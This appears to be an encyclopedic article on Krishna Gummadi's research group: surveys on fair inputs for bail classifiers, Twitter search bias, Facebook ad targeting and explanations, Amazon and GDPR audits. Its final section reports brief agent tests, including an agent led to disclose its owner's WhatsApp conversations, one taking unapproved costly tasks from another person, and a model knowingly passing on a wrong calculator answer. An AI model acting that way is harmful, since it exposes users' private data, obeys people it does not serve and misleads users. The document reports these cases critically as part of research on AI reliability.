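Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, used such judgements to choose a classifier's inputs. They asked 200 Mechanical Turk workers about nine inputs from the Broward County data, this time including age, sex and race, and did the same for 30 inputs from New York's records of police stops. The fairness score of a set of inputs S is the share of people who accept every input in it:

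fairness(S) = |⋂ U_f| / |U|, taken over every input f in S,

where U is everyone asked and U_f is those who accept input f. If nine people out of ten accept prior offences, five accept age and four accept both, then a classifier that uses both scores 0.4.

People may change their minds when they learn how an input affects the predictions, so the score has three versions. *Feature-apriori fairness* uses the answers people give when they know nothing about the effects. *Feature-accuracy fairness* counts those who would accept the input if it made predictions more accurate, and *feature-disparity fairness* counts those who would accept it even if it made one group more likely to be falsely labelled high-risk. The last two versions use these conditional answers only for inputs that actually have the effect, which the researchers checked by training classifiers. They reasoned that people are good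 at judging whether an input is private or voluntary but bad at guessing how it affects outcomes.

*The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier survey of 100 workers that shows how much these conditions matter. The third column there is for the question about an input that made Black people more likely than white people to get a high-risk assessment.

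| Input | Accept it | Accept it if more accurate | Accept it if it increases disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

A designer can then look for the most accurate classifier whose unfairness, defined as 1 minus the fairness score, stays below a limit t:

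maximise accuracy(S) subject to unfairness(S) ≤ t.

With nine inputs there are only 512 possible sets, so the researchers trained a classifier on each one. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion, so they relied on two properties of the unfairness score. Adding an input never lowers the score, and it raises the score less when the set is already large, because some of the people who object to the new input have already objected to another. This second property is called *submodularity*. A known algorithm for problems of this kind finds good sets quickly, and its choices were close to the best possible where the researchers could check them against an exhaustive search.

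Using only inputs that people considered fair made classifiers less accurate. In the 2016 experiments on the COMPAS data, a classifier with no inputs was right 55.6% of the time. The most accurate of the 512 classifiers reached 68.1%, but only 12% of people accepted all its inputs. The fairest classifier that used any information relied on prior offences alone. It had a fairness score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 63.0%, five percentage points below the most accurate one. The 2018 experiments showed which inputs accounted for the loss. As the researchers relaxed the limit on unfairness, accuracy jumped when prior offences were allowed, rose slowly as details of the charge were added, and jumped again at a limit of 0.55, when the best set dropped several accepted inputs so that it could include age.

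The score may also be stricter than people want. A classifier with ten inputs, each acceptable to 90% of people, would score zero if a different tenth of the population objected to each input. The score therefore favours classifiers that use very little information about a defendant.

Classifiers with high procedural fairness had small gaps in error rates between white and non-white people on both datasets. The inputs people accepted happened to have little correlation with race, and the researchers did not expect the pattern to hold everywhere. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) supports their caution. In an experiment on deliberately biased data, the classifier gave no weight to the sensitive attribute and scored almost perfectly on a procedural measure, yet outcomes differed between groups. That measure is based on an analysis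 of what drives a model's decisions rather than on surveys, so the experiment tests the general idea and not the 2018 score.

According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the three scores take a lot of work to compute, and people's judgements may shift as they learn more. The conditional questions cover two such shifts, but a bank or hospital could not simply reuse answers about bail.

### When a person makes the final decision

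In court, a judge decides what to do with a tool's prediction. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, tested how much difference such advice makes. They recruited 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, and showed each one descriptions of 50 real Broward County defendants. Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, saw a computer's prediction, and then answered again. They knew the computer was right 68% of the time.

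Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions, 340 of them toward the computer's. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, but they could have reached 68% by copying the computer's predictions.

The researchers reported that advice had a stronger effect when it predicted no new crime. That is true as a share of all predictions, but participants had disagreed with this kind of advice far more often to begin with. When participants disagreed with the advice, forecasts of a new crime were if anything more persuasive. By the researchers' counts, the number of predictions that contradicted a "new crime" forecast fell 26% after participants saw it, from 309 to 229, while the number that contradicted a "no new crime" forecast fell 18%, from 1,149 to 939.

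In follow-up experiments with 20 people per condition, telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended did not make them follow the computer's advice more. Paying them for correct answers didn't either, but paying them to agree with the computer did. The participants were laypeople judging hypothetical cases, and judges may behave differently. The study also measured accuracy, not fairness. Still, if judges are as reluctant to follow advice, choosing fair inputs for a tool will do little to make bail decisions fair.

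### Whether public opinion can set the standard

A survey shows what people believe, but the majority may be prejudiced or wrong. In the 2016 survey, 55% of respondents would have accepted gender as an input if it improved accuracy, so a majority vote could have approved using a trait that discrimination law often protects. Respondents were divided on other inputs, such as personality, which 46% thought fair to use and 44% thought unfair.

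Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors never claimed that a vote settles what is right. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness*, they wrote that the reasoning their respondents shared was not "objectively true" and probably depended on culture. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness*, they wrote that Mechanical Turk workers were not necessarily the right people to ask, and that a designer could use the same method with domain experts or any other group. This is a fair defence of the method, but someone still has to choose the group, and that choice affects the result.

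In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues measured how much people's views of fairness vary with their politics. Gummadi was not a co-author. A later version of the paper reports a December 2021 survey in which 329 US residents rated how fair it was to use each of eight inputs in bail decisions. Each step towards the conservative end of a five-point political scale went with ratings 0.24 points higher on average, or about one point between the extremes. But people of all political leanings ranked the inputs in nearly the same order. Liberal and conservative panels would therefore mostly agree on which input to remove first but disagree about how many to remove.

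Ratings also varied with personal experience. The 15% of respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. These are correlations in a small group, but they are directly relevant to Gummadi's definition of fairness, under which a computation is fair if the people subject to it perceive it as just. Few members of the public have been through a bail hearing, so the overall results of a representative survey can easily obscure the views that matter most under this definition.

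Evidence is mixed on whether better facts would bring people together. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, another study without Gummadi, asked 1,193 Americans about hiring and bail algorithms. Participants of all political leanings approved of an algorithm that treated everyone equally and disapproved of one that favoured historically privileged groups. They split over an "affirmative" algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals liked it as much as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as favouring the privileged. For bail, the split was between white and non-white participants.

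Lima and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to different beliefs about who is marginalised, which fits the 2018 finding that people disagree about facts more than about morals. However, some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that certain groups had suffered discrimination in hiring or bail, and this made no significant difference to their opinions. The text was short, so the test was weak, but the result suggests that supplying the facts may not be enough to change people's opinions.

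Beliefs about causes also shaped the answers in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers described cancer-detection systems for two racial groups to 85 people, most of whom knew something about machine learning. When separate models for the two groups were equally accurate, participants preferred a final system with equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten percentage points, participants tended to rate a system that kept the gap as fairest, especially if the group with less training data had the better results, which made the gap look like a real difference in how hard the cancer was to detect. They generally rated keeping the gap as fairer even than raising the worse-off group to the other's accuracy without making anyone worse off. The sample was small and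 far from representative.

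## Auditing platforms and judging AI agents

People can judge whether a system is fair only if they know what it does. In the bail surveys, the researchers could tell respondents which topics COMPAS covers, but Twitter, Facebook and Amazon keep most of the workings of their algorithms secret. Gummadi's group therefore *audits* such platforms, which means testing them without access to their code, by feeding them inputs or collecting their outputs.

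### Where the bias in Twitter search came from

A search for a politician can return one-sided results because most of the people posting about that politician lean one way, or because the ranking algorithm lifts one side's posts to the top. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017). Juhi Kulshrestha was one of Gummadi's doctoral students.

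Each tweet gets a score s between −1 (Republican) and 1 (Democratic). If n tweets match a query q, the *input bias* is their average score,

IB(q) = (1/n) Σ s_i,

which is what a user would see on average if Twitter showed matching tweets at random. Users pay most attention to the top of the list, so the *output bias* gives the first results more weight. It takes the average score of the top result, then of the top two, then of the top three, and so on down to rank r, and averages those averages:

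B(q, k) = (1/k) Σ s_i, over the top k results

OB(q, r) = (1/r) Σ B(q, k), for k from 1 to r.

The *ranking bias* is whatever the ranking added: RB = OB − IB.

Suppose three tweets match a query, one by a Democrat (scored 1) and two by Republicans (scored −1 each). The input bias is the average score, −1/3. If Twitter puts the Democrat's tweet first, the averages over the first one, two and three tweets are 1, 0 and −1/3. The output bias is the mean of those averages, 2/9, so the ranked list leans Democratic even though the matching tweets lean Republican overall. The ranking bias is the output bias minus the input bias, or 5/9.

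A 140-character tweet is hard to classify by its text, so the researchers scored the political leaning of the user who posted it. They inferred each user's interests from the accounts the user followed, then compared them with the interests of 865 known Democrats and 1,348 known Republicans. Among the users it could classify, the method was correct for 86% of Democratic senators, 98% of Republican senators and about 86% of ordinary users who stated their politics in their profiles.

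They collected data from 14 to 21 December 2015, a week with one Republican and one Democratic presidential primary debate. Their 25 queries were the names of 17 candidates and eight phrases for the debates. Every ten minutes they saved the top 20 results for each query, without logging in, to avoid personalized results. As input data, they collected more than 8.2 million tweets from Twitter's public data stream.

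| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Average of 3 Democratic candidates | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ted Cruz | −0.11 | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| Average of 14 Republican candidates | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |

Most of the lean in Sanders's results came from the people who tweeted about him. For Bush, the ranking turned a slightly Democratic pool into clearly Republican results. On average, the ranking moved candidates' results towards their own party, but Trump's top results leaned further towards his opponents than the pool did. Output bias also depended on the wording of the query. It was 0.53 for "republican debate" and 0.04 for "#gopdebate".

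Twitter's ranking favoured popular tweets, which could explain these results without any political preference in the algorithm. When the researchers ranked the tweets by number of retweets alone, they got similar figures for most queries (−0.46 for Bush, for instance). Popular tweets about Bush came mainly from Republicans.

The scores measure the political leaning of the person who wrote a tweet rather than of the tweet itself. In a check of 881 tweets, the two leanings agreed well for strongly partisan tweets but hardly at all for mild ones. The method also needs the complete input to the ranking, which Twitter published. Many search engines find and rank pages in a single step, and for those the researchers could only propose comparing results between engines. The measure also does not determine what the results should be. For example, an output bias of zero for Sanders would require Twitter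 to show a much larger share of Republican tweets about him than people were writing.

### Discriminatory advertising without sensitive attributes

In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", the company's estimate of how interested a user was in content about an ethnic community. In response, Facebook banned the attribute for housing, employment and financial advertisements. Speicher, Ali and colleagues showed why such a ban achieves little in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (2018). Till Speicher was then Gummadi's doctoral student, and Alan Mislove was a co-author.

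They first needed a way to tell when targeting is discriminatory. An advertiser's intent is hard to observe, and a test of intent would miss careless advertisers. Facebook's ban looked at which attributes an advertiser used, but there are too many ways to reach the same people. The researchers therefore proposed looking only at who ends up in the audience. RA is the *relevant audience*, meaning everyone who might find the advertisement useful, and TA is the audience the advertiser targets. For a sensitive group s,

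representation ratio = (|TA ∩ RA_s| / |RA_s|) / (|TA ∩ RA_¬s| / |RA_¬s|)

disparity = max(ratio, 1/ratio),

where ¬s means everyone outside the group. If a job advertisement targets 10% of the relevant women and 20% of the relevant men, the ratio for women is 0.5 and the disparity is 2. The researchers suggested 1.25 as the limit, which corresponds to the 80% rule for disparate impact. An advertisement for men's clothes could still go mostly to men, because its relevant audience is mostly male.

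The researchers then tried Facebook's three targeting methods, using North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and gender. They built audiences but sent them no advertisements.

The oldest method is to select people by attribute, and Facebook offered more than 1,100 ready-made attributes in the United States. Black voters in the test were 7.06 times as likely as others to have the "African American affinity" attribute, but they were also 6.44 times as likely to have "very liberal" politics and 4.91 times as likely to have an interest in online games. An advertiser who lost access to the affinity attribute could use "very liberal" with nearly the same effect. Advertisers could also type in other interests, and the researchers collected nearly 240,000 that Facebook recognised. Of the people interested in the newspaper *Nuestro Diario*, 98% had Facebook's "Hispanic affinity", compared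 with 16% of Facebook's US users. Facebook's suggestions for related interests made such substitutes easier to find. Starting from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, the researchers reached "The Sean Hannity Show", at 95%, in six steps.

Advertisers could also upload a list of names, addresses and phone numbers, which Facebook matched to accounts. The list doesn't need a column for race or gender, so banning attributes has no effect on it. The researchers uploaded 10,000 voters from each of several groups, and Facebook could reach between 57% and 71% of them. By Facebook's estimates, 91% of the reachable people on the women's list were women and 83% of those on the Black voters' list had African American affinity, but the figure for the Asian list was only 29%.

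In the third method, *look-alike* targeting, an advertiser asks Facebook to find people who resemble those on an existing list. From each list of 10,000 voters, Facebook built five audiences of about 4.2 million people each. For the lists based on race, all but one of these audiences exceeded the 1.25 limit. This is the most troubling of the three results, because Facebook's own algorithm selected the people and spread the bias of a small list to about 21 million users.

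The study shows what an advertiser could do, but not how often advertisers did it or who would have seen the advertisements. The researchers also assumed that the relevant audience had the same make-up as the general population. A regulator would have to work out the relevant audience for each real advertisement and know its members' race, which Facebook did not record directly.

In April 2018, two months after the study appeared, Facebook removed some categories that advertisers could use to exclude people, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2018) noted in comments to the US Federal Trade Commission. CDT did not describe the change as a response to the study. Speicher and his co-authors had found this kind of remedy inadequate.

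### What Facebook's explanations left out

A user who suspected unfair targeting could click a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" next to an advertisement. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, again including Gummadi and Mislove, became advertisers to test whether the answers were true.

The researchers recruited 35 volunteers, mostly through colleagues and relatives, whose browsers recorded every Facebook advertisement they saw and Facebook's explanation for it. They aimed 135 campaigns at these volunteers, using harmless advertisements for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and bid about three times Facebook's suggested price to make sure the advertisements appeared. Since they had chosen the targeting, they knew what a correct explanation would contain. At least one volunteer saw the advertisement in 96 campaigns,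 which produced 254 explanations.

Facebook never revealed more than one of the attributes the researchers selected, even in the 79 experiments that used two or three. When the attributes were of the same type, the explanation always gave the most common one. An advertiser could therefore hide a rare and sensitive attribute by adding one that nearly everybody has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device. When the types differed, demographic attributes took priority over interests, and interests over behaviour.

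Some explanations were misleading as well as incomplete. In 65 experiments, the researchers specified no location, yet Facebook told the volunteers that the advertiser might want to reach people living in their area. The researchers did not think this was deliberate.

Facebook also bought data from companies such as Acxiom, which compile information on people's finances and purchases. About 45% of the ready-made attributes for US users came from these *data brokers*. When an advertiser used one, the explanation gave the broker's name but not the attribute. Facebook's Ad Preferences page, which showed users what the company had inferred about them, listed none of the brokers' attributes.

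The study's 35 participants were colleagues and relatives, not a representative sample of Facebook's users. This does not undermine the main findings, because a single false or incomplete explanation is enough to show that Facebook's explanations are not always true and complete. Andreou and colleagues inferred from 23 experiments that Facebook picks the most common attribute, but they said they had not proved this general rule. The study also left out the auction in which advertisers compete for each user, so even a complete list of attributes would not fully explain why someone saw a particular ad.

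Facebook responded to these findings through the news site Quartz. Matt Hural, a product manager, said people consistently preferred "a few reasons". That preference for short explanations is plausible, but it doesn't justify picking the least informative reason. The company also said it was working to correct the location problem and that its review process aimed to catch malicious advertisers before their ads ran. After the study came out, Facebook stopped offering data brokers' attributes to advertisers, though it was also under heavy pressure over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million users.

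### Amazon's default seller and the right to one's own data

More recent audits examine online shopping and compliance with privacy law. Abhisek Dash, a postdoctoral researcher in Gummadi's group, has led much of this work.

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, an algorithm picks one offer as the default and puts it in the *Buy Box*, through which customers make most of their purchases. As *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024) explains, a customer may pay more or get worse service if the algorithm passes over a better offer. Amazon has said that the algorithm does not consider profitability. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), which draws on an audit by Dash and colleagues, reports that the algorithm appears to favor Amazon over other sellers. It adds that the data cannot show whether customers would have made the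 same choice. If they trust Amazon's delivery enough to pay extra for it, the algorithm's choices may match their own, so the audit does not prove that Amazon abuses its position.

The privacy audit uses the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The company must also tell them why it processes the data, how long it will keep the data and who receives it. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) found that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all left this information out of the files they sent to users. Some of it may be in the platforms' general policies, but the researchers argued that users should not have to search for it.

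To check the platforms' data, the researchers had automated accounts watch 20 to 25 short videos in each of nearly 30 sessions per platform, and compared their own logs with what the platforms returned. TikTok's files contained everything in the logs, and YouTube's contained 99.5%. Instagram's files left out the videos the accounts had watched in its Reels feed but included the accounts' likes of those videos.

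Real users' files showed that TikTok gave some people much less of their viewing history than others. Among 49 people who had used it for at least 450 days, some received about 180 days of history and others about 455, even within the same country. The automated tests could not have revealed this difference because they used only one account per platform.

The researchers also surveyed 400 people in Germany, France, Italy and Spain about the legal requirement that such information be both concise and transparent. Respondents took "concise" to mean giving only relevant information and "transparent" to mean giving all of it, so a company can hardly satisfy both. Facebook had defended its short explanations on similar grounds. The researchers responded with a browser extension, Know Your Data, that lets each user choose how much detail to see.

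In June 2026 MPI-SWS announced that Keerthana Karnam, Dash and Sepehr Mousavi would receive the runners-up prize in that year's privacy award, given by CNIL, the French data protection authority, and Inria, a French computer science institute. The main prize went to a study of covert tracking on Android phones, according to IMDEA Networks (2026), which co-led the study. The study of Facebook's explanations had won the same runners-up prize earlier, according to Gummadi's publication list.

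### Gummadi's views on AI agents

In *The foundations of AI systems are flaky*, an interview published by the Max Planck Society in May 2026, Gummadi discussed AI agents, programs that use an AI model to take actions on a person's behalf. He argued that a model such as GPT-5 is not active in itself and compared it to a car engine, which does little until someone connects it to fuel and a transmission. In his view, agency comes from the *computing architecture* around the model, meaning the rules and connections that designers create to let it search the web, run programs or send messages. The more decisions the architecture leaves to the model, the more of an agent it becomes. Similarly, he said, airport gate agents have hardly any agency when they must follow a rule book, but gain some when they may use their own judgement.

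His group has tested what happens when one of these connections fails. The researchers linked models to a calculator and replaced its answers with wrong ones. Responses varied, and one model identified a possible error, confirmed it with a rough estimate, and still passed on the wrong answer, reasoning that the user might know better. In another test, a weather tool reported 85 degrees Celsius in Boston. The system treated the unit as a mistake and changed it to Fahrenheit, although 85 degrees Fahrenheit is also implausible for Boston in February. Gummadi called the foundations of AI systems "extraordinarily flaky", but he did not say how often the models failed, so these anecdotes can't show how unreliable agents are in general.

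His students also experimented with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's computer and can use their files, email and messaging accounts. One student got it to disclose information about its owner's WhatsApp conversations with other people. Another person in the group gave a colleague's agent tasks the colleague had never approved, such as writing research reports, and the colleague had to pay for them. Gummadi argued that a human office assistant knows what to keep private and when to refuse a request, but an agent may not.

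When asked whether AI agents could develop intentions or consciousness, Gummadi replied that researchers don't know how to measure either, and that studying the architectures people build is more objective. He said an AI could not go massively wrong by acting in its own interest unless people designed "a catastrophically bad system", but added that people sometimes seem to be heading in that direction.

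Gummadi's claim covers only an AI that acts in its own interest. An agent might also do harm by pursuing its assigned task recklessly, for example by breaking into an outside system that a faulty setup left within reach. The faulty setup would be a design problem, the kind Gummadi emphasizes, but the model would also matter because a more cautious one might have stopped.

Gummadi complained that policy frameworks call for audits of large platforms for "systemic risks" without explaining how to carry them out, though he named no specific law. He said he tries to focus on turning such policies into workable procedures. His group's audits provide some of what these procedures need, such as a disparity limit that a regulator could check. But the audits relied on data that platforms chose to publish or were legally required to release, and a workable procedure would have to guarantee access to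 such data.
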